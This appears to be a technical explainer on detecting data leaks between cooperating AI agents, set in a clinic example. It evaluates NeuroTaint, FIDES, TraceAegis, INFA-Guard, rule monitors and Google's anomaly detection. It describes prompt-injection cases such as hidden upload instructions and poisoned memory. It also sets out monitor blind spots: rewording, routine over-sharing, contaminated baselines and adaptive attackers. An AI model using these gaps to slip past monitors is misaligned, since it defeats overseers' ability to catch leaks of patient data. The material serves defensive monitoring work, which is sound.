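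**Longest common subsequence.** This is the longest series of items that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. The score is its length divided by the length of the shorter text:

σ₂ = |LCS(source, sink)| / min(|source|, |sink|)

NeuroTaint flags an overlap score of at least 0.15. Cai and colleagues don't say whether they count words or characters, but one of their examples suggests words. They say the overlap between a seven-word instruction and its paraphrase is too small to flag because the two share only an email address. The score is 1/7, or about 0.14, if they count words, but it would be at least 0.33 if they counted characters, because the address makes up a third of the instruction.

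With a threshold this low, one shared word is enough to flag any argument of six words or fewer. If the patient's record contains the word "has", the comment "has a parking permit" scores 1/4, or 0.25, and NeuroTaint flags it.

**Embedding similarity.** An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. NeuroTaint uses a small public model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to produce the lists e, and measures the angle between them:

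σ₃ = (e_source · e_sink) / (‖e_source‖ ‖e_sink‖)

If the lists were only (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. NeuroTaint flags scores of at least 0.60, or at least 0.85 for text that an agent retrieved from memory or a document search.

Any such threshold trades missed leaks against false alarms. In AgentLeak's calibration set of 200 segments, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.85 cut false alarms from 12.4% to 1.2% but increased the share of leaks missed from 2.8% to 21.3%. Those settings don't carry over to NeuroTaint, because AgentLeak's scores come from a language model's judgement rather than from embeddings.

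**Chunk-by-chunk comparison.** One sensitive sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long record, so NeuroTaint also splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group with the sink. It flags the sink if any group scores above 0.60 and "coverage" is at least 0.10. Cai and colleagues don't define coverage. If it means the share of groups that match, this stage would miss a single matching group in a source of more than ten groups, which is the kind of case it is meant to catch.

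False alarms also become more likely as comparisons add up, as they do with AgentLeak's detector. If each unrelated group had an independent 1% chance of matching, a document of 100 such groups would have a 63% chance of at least one false match.

### One paraphrase through the stages

Suppose the patient's record reads, "Patient 4471 attended on Monday. Diagnosed with epilepsy. Prefers morning appointments." The scheduling agent then writes "Has a seizure disorder" in the calendar. The embedding scores in the table are illustrative.

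| Stage | Comparison | Score | Threshold | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | Planted string in the comment | 0 | 1 | No |
| Common subsequence | No shared words out of four | 0 | 0.15 | No |
| Embedding | Whole record and comment | 0.45 (illustrative) | 0.60 | No |
| Chunks | "Diagnosed with epilepsy" and comment | 0.72 (illustrative) | 0.60 | Yes |

If the scheduling agent had taken the diagnosis from shared memory instead, the threshold would be 0.85, so the score of 0.72 would be too low. NeuroTaint would have to rely on its what-if test.

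A high score shows that two texts have similar meanings, not that one came from the other. If the comment concerned a different patient with epilepsy, it would score the same 0.72 against patient 4471's record. The lineage records can rule out patient 4471's record as the source if the scheduling agent never received anything derived from it. But if the agent handled both patients in one session, the comparison can't show which patient's record the comment came from.

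### The what-if test

The EEG booking contains only a name, a time and a room, so all four comparisons should find nothing. NeuroTaint runs its what-if test when the comparisons find nothing but the graph still connects a source to the sink. It replaces the source's result with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and gives a language model both versions of the history. The model outputs whether the agent would still make the same call, with a confidence score from 0 to 1. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports implicit propagation.

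A model is prompted to predict what the agent would do, although one of the paper's examples describes this as querying the agent again. The prediction may be wrong, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the score isn't a calibrated probability, so answers with a confidence of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time.

The test can also fail when the same information arrives twice. If the scheduling agent learns of the epilepsy from both the task message and a memory note, it would still book the EEG room in each test, because NeuroTaint removes only one source at a time. The test would then wrongly indicate that neither source influenced the booking. Xu and colleagues measured this weakness with actual removals. On duplicated content, removing one input at a time scored between 54.0 and 68.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.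 The clinic could reduce the problem by using its lineage records to remove every copy of the diagnosis at once.

For an open model, the clinic could instead measure how much small changes to an input affect the output. Xu and colleagues show that common versions of this measurement contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word it output. If the model gave "60 minutes" a probability of 99%, that factor is 0.01, which shrinks the measured effect even if the diagnosis determined the answer. The open model Qwen3-8B assigned a probability at least that high to one in five of the outputs they examined.

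### Running the agent again

Repeating the run gives better evidence than a prediction. *AgentSentry* (2026), a defence against hidden instructions, re-executes the agent several times with side effects turned off, using the original tool result in some runs and a cleaned version in others. It also runs both versions with the user's request masked, to see what the agent does without the request.

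Repeated runs need a control because agents behave partly at random. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) study how to find the mistake that made an agent fail. They restore the exact state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the agent continue five times. They also replay the original action five times and subtract its success rate from the replacement's. When they replayed 143 recorded runs unchanged, 40 had a different outcome in at least two of the five replays.

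The clinic could adapt this method by replacing the diagnosis rather than the action:

effect = (share of original runs that book the EEG room) − (share of neutral runs that do)

If the scheduling agent books the room in all five original runs and in none of the neutral ones, the diagnosis almost certainly influenced the booking. Three bookings against two could easily be chance. The method requires a test copy of the calendar and everything else the agent can change. Canale and Soulis used a simulated back office that behaves the same way every time, which is much easier to restore than a working clinic.

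The clinic should also save the model's answers from any what-if test, because the model may answer differently if the test is repeated. Text comparisons always give the same result on the same log. *SafeFlow* (2026), which reconstructs data paths between agents, also combines variable and repeatable steps. A model helps build the graph of these paths, so the graph can vary between runs, but fixed rules always produce the same verdict for a given graph.

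### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a benchmark they built with 20 scenarios in each of 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the 400 scenarios, the source is supposed to reach or influence the sink. The other 200 contain no such propagation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini acted as the agent. The researchers ran each scenario five times and counted it as detected if NeuroTaint flagged at least three runs.

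NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows, missed 13 and raised 16 false alarms. Its recall was 0.935 (187/200) and its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 0.921 (187/203). Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for Cai and colleagues' version of FIDES. In real use, flows of concern may occur in far fewer than half of runs, which would lower NeuroTaint's precision.

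| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint recall | FIDES recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 15 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 0.882 | 0.471 |
| Match with part of a long text | 15 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| What-if test | 40 | 0.925 | 0.425 |

The rows group scenarios by the kind of evidence each was designed to need, not by the stage that detected it. Because its threshold is so low, the wording comparison may also have flagged some scenarios in the other rows. The paper mentions tests with individual stages removed, but the section it cites for them contains only these recall figures, so we can't tell how much each stage contributes.

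The audit is cheap. It adds an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each what-if query takes about 457 tokens.

### Three groups of errors

In ten of the 13 missed flows, the data lost meaning over several steps, including seven flows with several rewrites between source and sink. In the clinic, "epilepsy" might become "recurrent episodes", then "neurology follow-up", then "specialist visit". Each phrase is close to the one before it, but the last could describe hundreds of patients. The clinic could compare each version with the previous one instead of only the first with the last, though every extra comparison might add a false alarm.

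In the other three missed flows, the source changed the agent's action but left little trace in the arguments, and the what-if test did not detect the influence.

**False attribution.** The 16 false alarms came mostly from scenarios where the sink's text resembled the source for some other reason.

| Harmless scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint false alarms | FIDES false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and sink both present, no propagation | 140 | 1 | 94 |
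| Clean runs | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Sink on the same topic as the source | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Content the model could have known already | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint flagged every scenario in which the source and sink merely shared a topic. Its overall false-positive rate is only 8% mainly because TaintBench contains so few such scenarios. In the last two rows together, it flagged 15 of 20 scenarios, or 75%. Nearly every text in a clinic concerns patients and their conditions, so half of a clinic's harmless flows could easily resemble those 20. The overall false-positive rate would then be about 38%.

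Cai and colleagues also had a second model review the 203 alerts and decide which flows to block. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms but also 8 of the 187 real flows. This result is probably too favourable, because the reviewer received each scenario's "flow family", which a clinic's reviewer would not have. A name such as "topical-overlap control" in that field would have revealed the answer.

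### How fair the comparison with FIDES is

Cai and colleagues built both NeuroTaint and its main test, TaintBench. They fixed the labels before comparing the tools, and two of them checked every scenario template. But TaintBench's categories closely match NeuroTaint's stages, so it mostly contains the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was designed to find. On two benchmarks from other researchers, NeuroTaint and FIDES performed nearly equally, with F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993 on the basic version of InjecAgent and 0.760 for both on part of ToolEmu. Those benchmarks label unsafe actions rather than data flows, so the results neither confirm nor refute NeuroTaint's advantage on TaintBench.

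FIDES also has a different purpose, which is to enforce a rule about which data may influence which actions, whether or not any content moves. If an agent reads an untrusted web page and then sends an email, FIDES is supposed to flag the email even if it contains nothing from the page. TaintBench counts that as a false alarm, which probably explains most of the 94 in the table.

The number of flows that FIDES missed is harder to explain because, in the published design, every model output inherits the labels of its inputs, so a label shouldn't disappear within a session. But Cai and colleagues' version flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Among the harmless scenarios, it flagged eight out of ten in each of 12 frameworks but none in AutoGen or LangGraph, although all the frameworks use the same scenario templates. This pattern suggests that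 their version didn't recognise some frameworks' tools.

Cai and colleagues also report that FIDES misses their example in which a poisoned search result makes an agent call an upload tool. But in Costa and colleagues' design, the choice of tool would inherit the search result's untrusted label, so a policy that treats uploading as a consequential action would block the call.

FIDES's F1 score of 0.522 was lower than the 0.667 that a tool would get by flagging everything, with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The version of FIDES in this test flagged 54% of the real flows and 53% of the harmless scenarios, which is close to guessing. Its score is therefore poor evidence about how well label tracking works.

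NeuroTaint's low false-alarm rate may also depend on its settings. The paper says that "safe-control policies" use an embedding threshold of 0.95 instead of 0.60, but doesn't define the term. If it refers to the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint used a stricter threshold on the runs where it should raise no alarm. The low rate would then not carry over to a clinic, which can't know in advance which runs are harmless.

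The clinic could still combine the two methods, using FIDES-style labels to list every sink the diagnosis could have reached and text comparisons to decide which to examine first. Sinks with low similarity scores should stay on the list, because the diagnosis may have influenced an action without appearing in it.

### Why recall falls with a stronger agent

Cai and colleagues repeated the test with other models acting as the agent. NeuroTaint's recall was 0.905 with GPT-4.1, but only 0.521 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.547 with Claude Opus 4.6. Its precision with Opus 4.6 was 0.889, not much lower than before.

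Recall fell at least partly because the stronger agents didn't carry out some of the flows. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction to upload a file. GPT-4.1 mini follows the instruction and NeuroTaint detects the flow, but Opus 4.6 ignores it, so no data reaches the sink. TaintBench labels the scenario by its design rather than by what happened in the run, so the Opus 4.6 run still counts as a missed flow.

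The reported recall is therefore the product of two rates:

reported recall = (share of flows that happened) × (share of those that NeuroTaint found)

With Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found 54.7% of the intended flows, but Cai and colleagues don't report how many of those flows happened, so we can't separate NeuroTaint's detection rate from the rate at which intended flows happened. If all of them happened, its detection rate was only 54.7%. If it detected 93.5% of the flows that happened, as in the main test, then about 58% of the intended flows happened (0.547 / 0.935).

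The number of scenarios may also have changed. With 200 positive scenarios, recall has to be a multiple of 0.005. The reported 0.547 isn't, but it matches 104 out of 190. All six recall figures for NeuroTaint and FIDES on the three additional models are consistent with 190 positive scenarios, but the paper doesn't mention leaving any out.

If a clinic's alerts fell by half after it switched to a stronger model, the new agents might be leaking less, or they might be rewording the data in ways the monitor can't recognise. To find out, someone has to read a sample of the new runs, including runs that raised no alert, and record which data flows happened.

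## Detecting unusual spread between agents

The methods described so far track particular data, such as one patient's diagnosis. Anomaly detection instead compares what the agents did with what someone expected them to do, and raises an alert when the difference is large enough, so it can reveal a leak that nobody wrote a rule for. But it also raises alerts about harmless but rare runs, such as the clinic's first booking for a patient who needs an interpreter.

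### Where the expectations come from

In their survey of agent logging, Wang and colleagues group anomaly detectors by how they judge a run. Some convert the run into signals, such as timing, repetition and the order of steps, and compare these with earlier runs or with a fixed pattern. Others give a language model the run and its task and rely on the model's verdict. Only nine of the survey's 90 studies are about anomaly detection, and the survey marks only four of those as applicable to teams of agents.

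A clinic could choose among four methods:

| Method | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Message counts, lengths, times and recipients | Compares each number with its usual range | An alert for any number outside its range |
| Tool-call sequences | The order of tool calls, with their inputs and results | Compares the run with sequences from past runs | A flagged run and the kind of mismatch |
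| Message graphs | Who messaged whom, and the text | Compares each agent with its neighbours and its own earlier messages | A score for each agent |
| Rules and model reviewers | The log of a run, with a set of rules or a description of the task | Checks each rule, or has a model judge the run | A broken rule, or a verdict with an explanation |

### Volume, timing and recipients

The simplest detectors count things. A control chart, a method from factory quality control, sets an upper and a lower limit for a measurement and raises an alert when a new value falls outside them. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, use the standard limits:

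lower limit = μ − kσ
upper limit = μ + kσ

Here μ is the average over a reference period, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how much the values vary) and k sets the sensitivity. Suppose the intake agent's requests to the scheduling agent average 400 characters with a standard deviation of 50. With k = 3, the limits are 250 and 550. A request that contains a whole patient record might run to 4,000 characters, far above the upper limit. A request that adds only the word "epilepsy" is eight characters longer than usual, so the chart does not flag it.

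A message's recipient is often more informative than its length. If the intake agent has never sent a message to the reporting agent, the first such message is worth an alert, whatever it contains. An unusual volume of memory reads is also informative. The reporting agent received six notes from the memory store last Friday, so 300 on another Friday would stand out.

The number of false alarms depends on k and on how many measurements the clinic checks. If a measurement follows the normal distribution, 0.27% of ordinary values fall outside limits set at k = 3. A clinic that checks 30 measurements every hour for ten hours makes 300 comparisons a day, so it would get about 0.8 false alarms a day. At k = 2, 4.6% of ordinary values fall outside the limits, and the clinic would get about 14. Real message counts don't follow the normal distribution exactly, so the clinic should set k from its own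 logs.

### TraceAegis and tool-call sequences

A sequence detector learns which tools an agent normally calls and in what order. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, describe one such system and test it on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It builds its profile in four steps:

1. A gateway between the agent and its tools logs the input, result and position of every call. TraceAegis needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.
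2. TraceAegis assigns each tool a level according to how early it appears in past harmless runs. Looking up symptoms is at level 1, analysing them is at level 2 and the departments are at level 3. Tools on the same level can run in any order, so orthopaedics may come before psychiatry or after it.
3. It splits each run into units that move down the levels. A run that visited both departments becomes "look up, analyse, orthopaedics" and "look up, analyse, psychiatry".
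4. A language model summarises all the units that have the same sequence as one rule with conditions. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the rule lists both as reasons for an orthopaedic referral.

TraceAegis then checks whether every unit in each new run has appeared before and, if so, whether the conditions hold. A run that skips the symptom lookup fails the first check, and one that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails the second.

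Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal runs from the hospital agent, and the same number of each from an agent that handles a car manufacturer's purchase requests. In half of the abnormal runs, malicious instructions or tool results produced unfamiliar sequences. The other half follow a familiar sequence, but the details don't fit.

The paper doesn't report false-positive rates, but we can calculate them from its other figures. With the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis found 289 of the 300 abnormal hospital runs, and its precision of 0.967 implies 10 false alarms. The reported accuracy of 0.965 fits only if the test included 300 harmless runs rather than all 1,300. The false-positive rate is therefore 10/300, or 3.3%. The table lists the rates calculated this way for four of the five models tested.

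| Model used by TraceAegis | Hospital: recall | Hospital: false positives | Purchasing: recall | Purchasing: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 7.7% | 93.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.0% | 15.7% | 86.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3% | 36.0% | 71.3% | 21.7% |

If the hospital rates held at the clinic, its 200 runs a day would produce about seven false alarms with DeepSeek-V3 and 72 with Gemma. The two models' recall differs by only three percentage points, so a buyer who compared only recall would miss the difference in false alarms.

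Splitting runs into units greatly improves detection. When Liu and colleagues turned it off, the GPT-OSS version's accuracy on the hospital runs fell from 94.7% to 42.0%, and it flagged 74% of the harmless runs, a figure calculated from its precision and recall. Without the splitting, the rules had merged visits to several departments into one muddled pattern.

The test may have been easier than it looks because the runs differed in length. Harmless hospital runs averaged 4.7 tool calls, compared with 3.4 for unfamiliar sequences and 6.6 for familiar sequences with the wrong details. Counting the calls might have separated some of these runs without any profile, but the paper doesn't compare TraceAegis with a call counter. Liu and colleagues also tried the system on attacks by a technology company's internal testing team. It flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences, a recall of 94.3%, which the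 paper calls accuracy. The paper doesn't report how many of the company's harmless runs TraceAegis flagged.

None of these tests measured spread between agents. In the clinic, a profile of this kind would flag the intake agent if it read a patient record and then called an email tool for the first time. But a tool gateway doesn't record messages between agents in the same program, so the clinic would have to route requests to the scheduling agent through the gateway, as if that agent were a tool. Even then, a request containing the diagnosis would follow the usual sequence, so only the second check could catch it, and only if the rule describes what a request normally contains.

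### INFA-Guard and message graphs

Graph detectors treat each agent as a point and each message as a link between two points. *SAIGuard* (2026) compares its defence for agent teams with several of these detectors, including PREM, which looks for an agent whose messages differ from its neighbours' messages, and TAM, which looks for an agent that agrees only weakly with its neighbours. Comparing neighbours makes sense when all the agents are working on the same question. The clinic's three agents have different jobs, so they differ from their neighbours even when nothing is wrong.

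Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *INFA-Guard*, study how an attack spreads through a team over several rounds of discussion. They distinguish attackers from "infected" agents, which were harmless until an attacker persuaded them. The distinction matters because an infected agent can continue to mislead others after the attacker has gone. INFA-Guard works as follows:

1. A small language model converts every reply and message into an embedding.
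2. For each agent, the system combines its latest reply, the change since the previous round and the average of all rounds so far.
3. A graph neural network, which mixes each agent's numbers with those of the agents it talks to, estimates two probabilities: that the agent is an attacker and that it is infected.
4. The system checks whether the result makes sense on the graph. It clears a supposedly infected agent that is far from any attacker and shows no rising trend. Otherwise, if the agent has no suspicious neighbours, it labels the likeliest neighbour as an attacker or infected.
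5. It replaces attackers with copies of a harmless agent, and a language model rewrites the replies of infected ones.

Step 4 relies on the fact that an agent can catch the infection only from an agent it communicates with. Zhou and colleagues also build this into training by adding a penalty for each agent i:

penalty = Pᵢ(infected) × (1 − A)² × (1 − I)²

A is the highest attacker probability among the agent's neighbours, and I is the highest infection probability among them. If an agent's infection probability is 0.8 and both A and I are 0.1, the penalty is about 0.52. If one neighbour is probably an attacker, with A = 0.9, the penalty falls below 0.01.

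The table shows the share of agents that behaved maliciously or gave wrong answers after each round. The first four rows come from teams running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory, no defence | 27.3% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| Poisoned memory, INFA-Guard | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Malicious tools, no defence | 37.5% | 55.8% | 67.5% |
| Malicious tools, INFA-Guard | 6.2% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
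| 20 agents, no defence | 15.1% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
| 20 agents, INFA-Guard | 9.0% | 9.7% | 9.1% |
| 50 agents, no defence | 13.3% | 15.0% | 17.3% |
| 50 agents, INFA-Guard | 10.2% | 9.6% | 9.2% |

G-Safeguard, an earlier graph detector that looks only for the original attackers, left 18.0% of agents compromised after three rounds in the memory test and 13.1% in the tool test. But INFA-Guard did worse than a system called AgentSafe against malicious tools when the teams ran on Qwen3-235B, leaving 3.7% of agents compromised compared with AgentSafe's 0.3%.

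These figures measure the outcome of the whole defence, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the detector itself is right. Part of the gain may come from the rewriting step, which prompts GPT-4o, a stronger model than the GPT-4o-mini agents it corrects, to give the correct answer. On a quiz question, a strong model that rewrites a wrong answer lowers the failure rate even if the detector picked that agent for a bad reason. The detector also needs training examples with labelled attackers, which few clinics have.

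This kind of spread also differs from the clinic's main problem. An agent counts as infected when its answer changes from right to wrong, but a booking request that mentions epilepsy is a correct request that contains too much information. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for catching agent failures, notes that researchers have tested graph detectors such as G-Safeguard on injected attackers rather than on ordinary faults. Half of the AgentLeak scenarios involved no attacker. INFA-Guard might catch a referral letter whose hidden text changes the intake agent's messages and then the scheduling agent's replies, but it would probably miss a polite booking request that names the diagnosis.

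### Rules about the order of events

Rules don't need past runs, because a person writes down what should happen. Kekatos and colleagues, whose replay of recorded runs appeared earlier, used five general rules. An agent needs an earlier approval before it deletes something, disables a protection, makes a payment, sends data out or changes a device's settings. The rule for deletion has this form:

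for every action a: if a is destructive, someone approved a at an earlier time

The MonPoly software reads the log and reports every point where a rule is broken. In one recorded run, an agent searches a database, reads an entry, confirms the deletion and then deletes the entry. MonPoly raises no alert because the confirmation came before the deletion. Without the confirmation, the deletion would have triggered an alert.

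The rules flagged 347 of the 483 attacks (71.8%) in STAC, a set of attacks assembled from steps that look harmless individually. STAC contains no harmless runs. The 29.3% false-positive rate given earlier comes from AgentDojo, where the rules flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%.

The main cause was the missing approvals described earlier. Without them, the rules flagged every risky action, as a simple list of risky words would have done. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where payments are part of the job, the five rules together caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. On travel tasks, they caught 16.5% of successful attacks and flagged 11.1% of harmless runs.

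Missing timestamps prevented the researchers from testing rules with time limits on these runs. They didn't themselves add false alarms, because the rules accepted an approval from any earlier time. The researchers wrote their own logs to show how a rule with a time limit works. If consent is valid for 24 hours, MonPoly accepts an export 12 hours after consent and flags one 48 hours after.

Rules about the order of steps also detect privacy leaks poorly. On R-Judge, a third benchmark, the five rules flagged only 23.6% of 301 unsafe records and also flagged 16.3% of 270 safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the benchmark's unsafe cases concern content, including privacy leaks, and can't be detected from the order of the steps.

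More specific rules help a little. One rule for office tasks flagged an email only if the recipient had never appeared as a contact or participant in an earlier tool result. Compared with flagging every unapproved email, it lowered false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% but also lowered detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. In the clinic, a rule like this would catch a weekly summary sent to an unknown address but miss one that names patient 4471 and goes to the right managers.

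### Models that review a run

A model reviewer receives the log of a run, the task and perhaps the agents' instructions, and returns a verdict with an explanation. Unlike a statistical detector, it could flag the intake agent's message on the first day, because booking a visit doesn't require a diagnosis.

Logs from several agents can be too long for one model to review reliably. Some systems in Wang and colleagues' survey arrange the log in a hierarchy or extract the relevant passages before judging it. Another reviews each agent separately and combines the results with an overview of the whole run. Detecting cross-agent leaks requires the overview, because the scheduling agent's log alone doesn't show what the intake agent had access to.

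Liu and colleagues also had each model judge the runs without TraceAegis's profile, which gives some idea of the error rates. The false-positive rates below are again calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Model and test | Recall alone | False positives alone | Recall with profile | False positives with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, hospital | 77.7% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 7.7% |
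| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 49.0% | 2.3% | 93.3% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, hospital | 77.7% | 5.0% | 96.3% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 75.7% | 4.0% | 93.3% | 7.0% |

The models missed between 22% and 51% of the abnormal runs on their own. A profile of normal runs helped a lot, but it also raised the false-positive rate in three of the four cases. Newer models might do better on their own, but they would still need a description of a clinic's customs.

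An agent's instructions can also mislead a reviewer. If the intake agent's instructions include "always give full context", the reviewer may treat a message containing the whole record as normal because it follows them. The clinic should also give the reviewer its flow policy, so that the verdict doesn't depend on the model's assessment of what a scheduler needs.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

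Having a large model read every run is expensive, so Google uses a cheaper screen first. Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes the product, which was in private preview in September 2026. A first layer scans all traffic and flags statistically unusual sessions. A language model then examines them in detail. If a case needs a closer look, a third layer analyses individual tool calls.

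In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, each time starting further down the list, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails, and the session breaks no explicit rule. The first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The model then classifies the exchange as systematic scraping. The system reports "Resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends measures such as limiting how often the user can call the tool.

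The 95% is the system's estimate for that one session, not a measure of how often such findings are correct. Help Net Security gives no recall or false-positive rate, and Google doesn't appear to have published any. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* says the reasoning layer can distinguish complex business logic from unauthorised action, a claim that error rates would test.

The design has a weakness for leaks like the clinic's, because the model examines only what the first layer flags:

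overall recall = (share of leaks the screen flags) × (share of those the model confirms)

If the screen flagged 60% of leaks and the model confirmed 90% of those, the system would find 54%. The screen can easily flag a scraping session with hundreds of calls, but it might miss a booking request with one extra word. The model would then never receive that request, even if it would have detected the problem immediately.

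The listed detectors cover tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, cascading failures between agents, and agents that abandon their role. None specifically covers an agent that passes on more data than a task needs. Google is working on a way for customers to define their own anomalies and check the definitions against past traffic, which would let a clinic add its flow policy.

Google's system discovers only agents that run on Google's platform, use its development kit and log full prompts and responses. It doesn't analyse those agents until someone enables monitoring. A clinic's dashboard could therefore show no alerts because the system never discovered the clinic's reporting agent. Detection runs outside the live request, so it doesn't delay the agent, but it can't stop the first bad call. An application can retrieve the findings and block later calls.

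### When over-sharing is the normal pattern

The main blind spot of a learned baseline is a leak that happens every day. Suppose a developer wrote "always give full context" into the intake agent's instructions before the clinic opened, so every request to the scheduling agent has contained the whole patient record. The messages are all about 4,000 characters long, they go to the usual recipient, and the tools run in the usual order. A detector that learned from these runs would treat the leak as normal.

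A control chart might also raise an alert when the developer fixes the problem. All of the clinic's earlier messages were harmful, so when the developer removes the instruction and the requests shrink from 4,000 characters to 400, the chart flags the first harmless one.

Over-sharing between agents is probably often routine, so a baseline of normal behavior would include it. In AgentLeak, messages between agents leaked data in 68.8% of traces, so a baseline built from similar runs would consist mostly of runs with leaks. A flow policy catches routine over-sharing because it doesn't depend on how often a message occurs. Anomaly detection is better suited to changes, such as a new recipient or a sudden rise in the number of records an agent reads.

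Attackers who adapt to a detector can lower its detection rate, so results from fixed test sets probably overstate how well it would work against them.

### Contaminated baselines

A leak can go undetected even if it occurred in only some of the reference runs. Suppose 10% of the requests in the clinic's reference period contained the whole record, at 4,000 characters, and the rest had 400 characters. The average is then 760 characters and the standard deviation about 1,080. With k = 3, the upper limit is roughly 4,000, so a new request with the whole record no longer exceeds it.

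If a share p of the baseline messages are leaks of the same length and the rest are all the same shorter length, each leak lies √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above the average, no matter how long the leaks are. At p = 0.1, that is exactly 3. A chart with k = 3 therefore can't reliably flag leaks of a similar size once they make up a tenth of the baseline.

The clinic can catch contamination at this level by reading a small sample of messages. If 10% of messages are leaks, 30 randomly chosen messages have a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). The clinic could do this for each pair of agents before setting limits. It could also base the limits on the median, which a few extreme values barely affect, though this stops working once leaks make up about half the messages.

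Sequence profiles are more fragile. TraceAegis first checks whether a unit has appeared before, so a single bad run among 1,000 could make a harmful sequence look familiar. A sample of 30 would include that run only 3% of the time, so the clinic should check every reference run against its flow policy. New runs can add relationships between tools, but by design they can't remove any that TraceAegis found earlier, so the clinic should rebuild the profile from the beginning whenever it finds a bad run.

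Detectors that update themselves can become contaminated during use. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes one that averages the internal activations of agents in harmless runs and flags any agent whose activations are too far from that average. The detector updates the average as the agents work, so if it misses a compromised agent, that agent's activations become part of the new average. It updates gradually to limit the damage.

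### Changing workloads

A baseline also goes out of date when the work changes. Helm and colleagues showed this with a simulated team of five agents that answered 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, and the agents learned the new ones from each other. The researchers charted how the team's answers shifted as a whole. With limits fixed from steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms, although the agents were only keeping up to date. When the limits came from the latest 200 steps instead, the values mostly stayed inside them.

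The test didn't fully reproduce live monitoring, because the method placed each step on the chart using data from the whole simulation, including later steps that a working monitor wouldn't have. Moving limits also adapt to harmful changes if the changes are slow enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this choice between flagging legitimate learning and accepting slow harm, but they haven't proved it.

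The clinic should track the number of messages per booking rather than the total number of messages. If a flu outbreak doubles the number of bookings, the total doubles too, but the number of messages per booking should stay about the same. A new model is harder to allow for, because it may write longer messages from its first day. The clinic should then collect a new baseline and rely on its flow policy in the meantime.

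The clinic can also keep the old limits on a second chart. If only that chart raises an alert, the agents' behaviour has changed since the clinic set those limits, and someone should read a few runs to find out why.

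## Testing the monitor and investigating an alert

If a monitor raises no alerts for a month, the agents may be handling data properly or the monitor may be broken. The clinic can find out which by staging leaks of an invented patient's data and counting how many the monitor reports.

### An acceptance test

The order of the steps matters, because a detector can't find a leak in a channel that nothing logs.

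1. **Plant a canary in every channel.** A script sends a different unique string through each of the seven channels. It uses the harness's own functions, because a model might leave the string out. The monitor should report all seven. Exact copies are easy to detect, so a missed canary probably means that nothing logs that channel.
2. **Check that every transfer leaves a record.** The script triggers all eight transfers, including the rare ones. It can force a compaction by filling the context, and a rollback by making a tool fail. The tester then runs the lineage query from the invented diagnosis and compares the result with the route the script used.
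3. **Inject known faults.** The clinic could start with the six fault families in Shah and Kathrotia's test and add ordinary mistakes, such as an instruction to "always give full context". Some faults should produce no error message. Every faulty run also needs a harmless counterpart, including runs about two patients with the same condition.
4. **Measure recall for each kind of propagation.** Copied text, reworded text, influence on a decision and reuse from memory each need their own figure.
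5. **Repeat the test after any change of model or framework.** The clinic should keep the cases and the pass mark the same, so that the results are comparable.

A monitor with high overall recall can still do worse on one kind of flow. NeuroTaint, the tool that looks for reworded data in a log, found 93.5% of the flows in its benchmark. Cai and colleagues report that it found all 60 flows that kept some of the original wording and 28 of the 30 that crossed sessions or agents, but only 35 of the 42 (83%) that went through several rewrites. A clinic whose agents reword everything should expect recall closer to 83%.

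The tester also has to read the text that arrived to confirm that each planted flow happened, because an agent may ignore the instruction meant to cause it. A handful of cases is weak evidence of high recall. If the monitor finds all 20 planted flows of one kind, its true recall could still be as low as 86%, since a monitor with that recall would find all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same standard, it takes 59 flows without a miss to support a claim of 95% recall.

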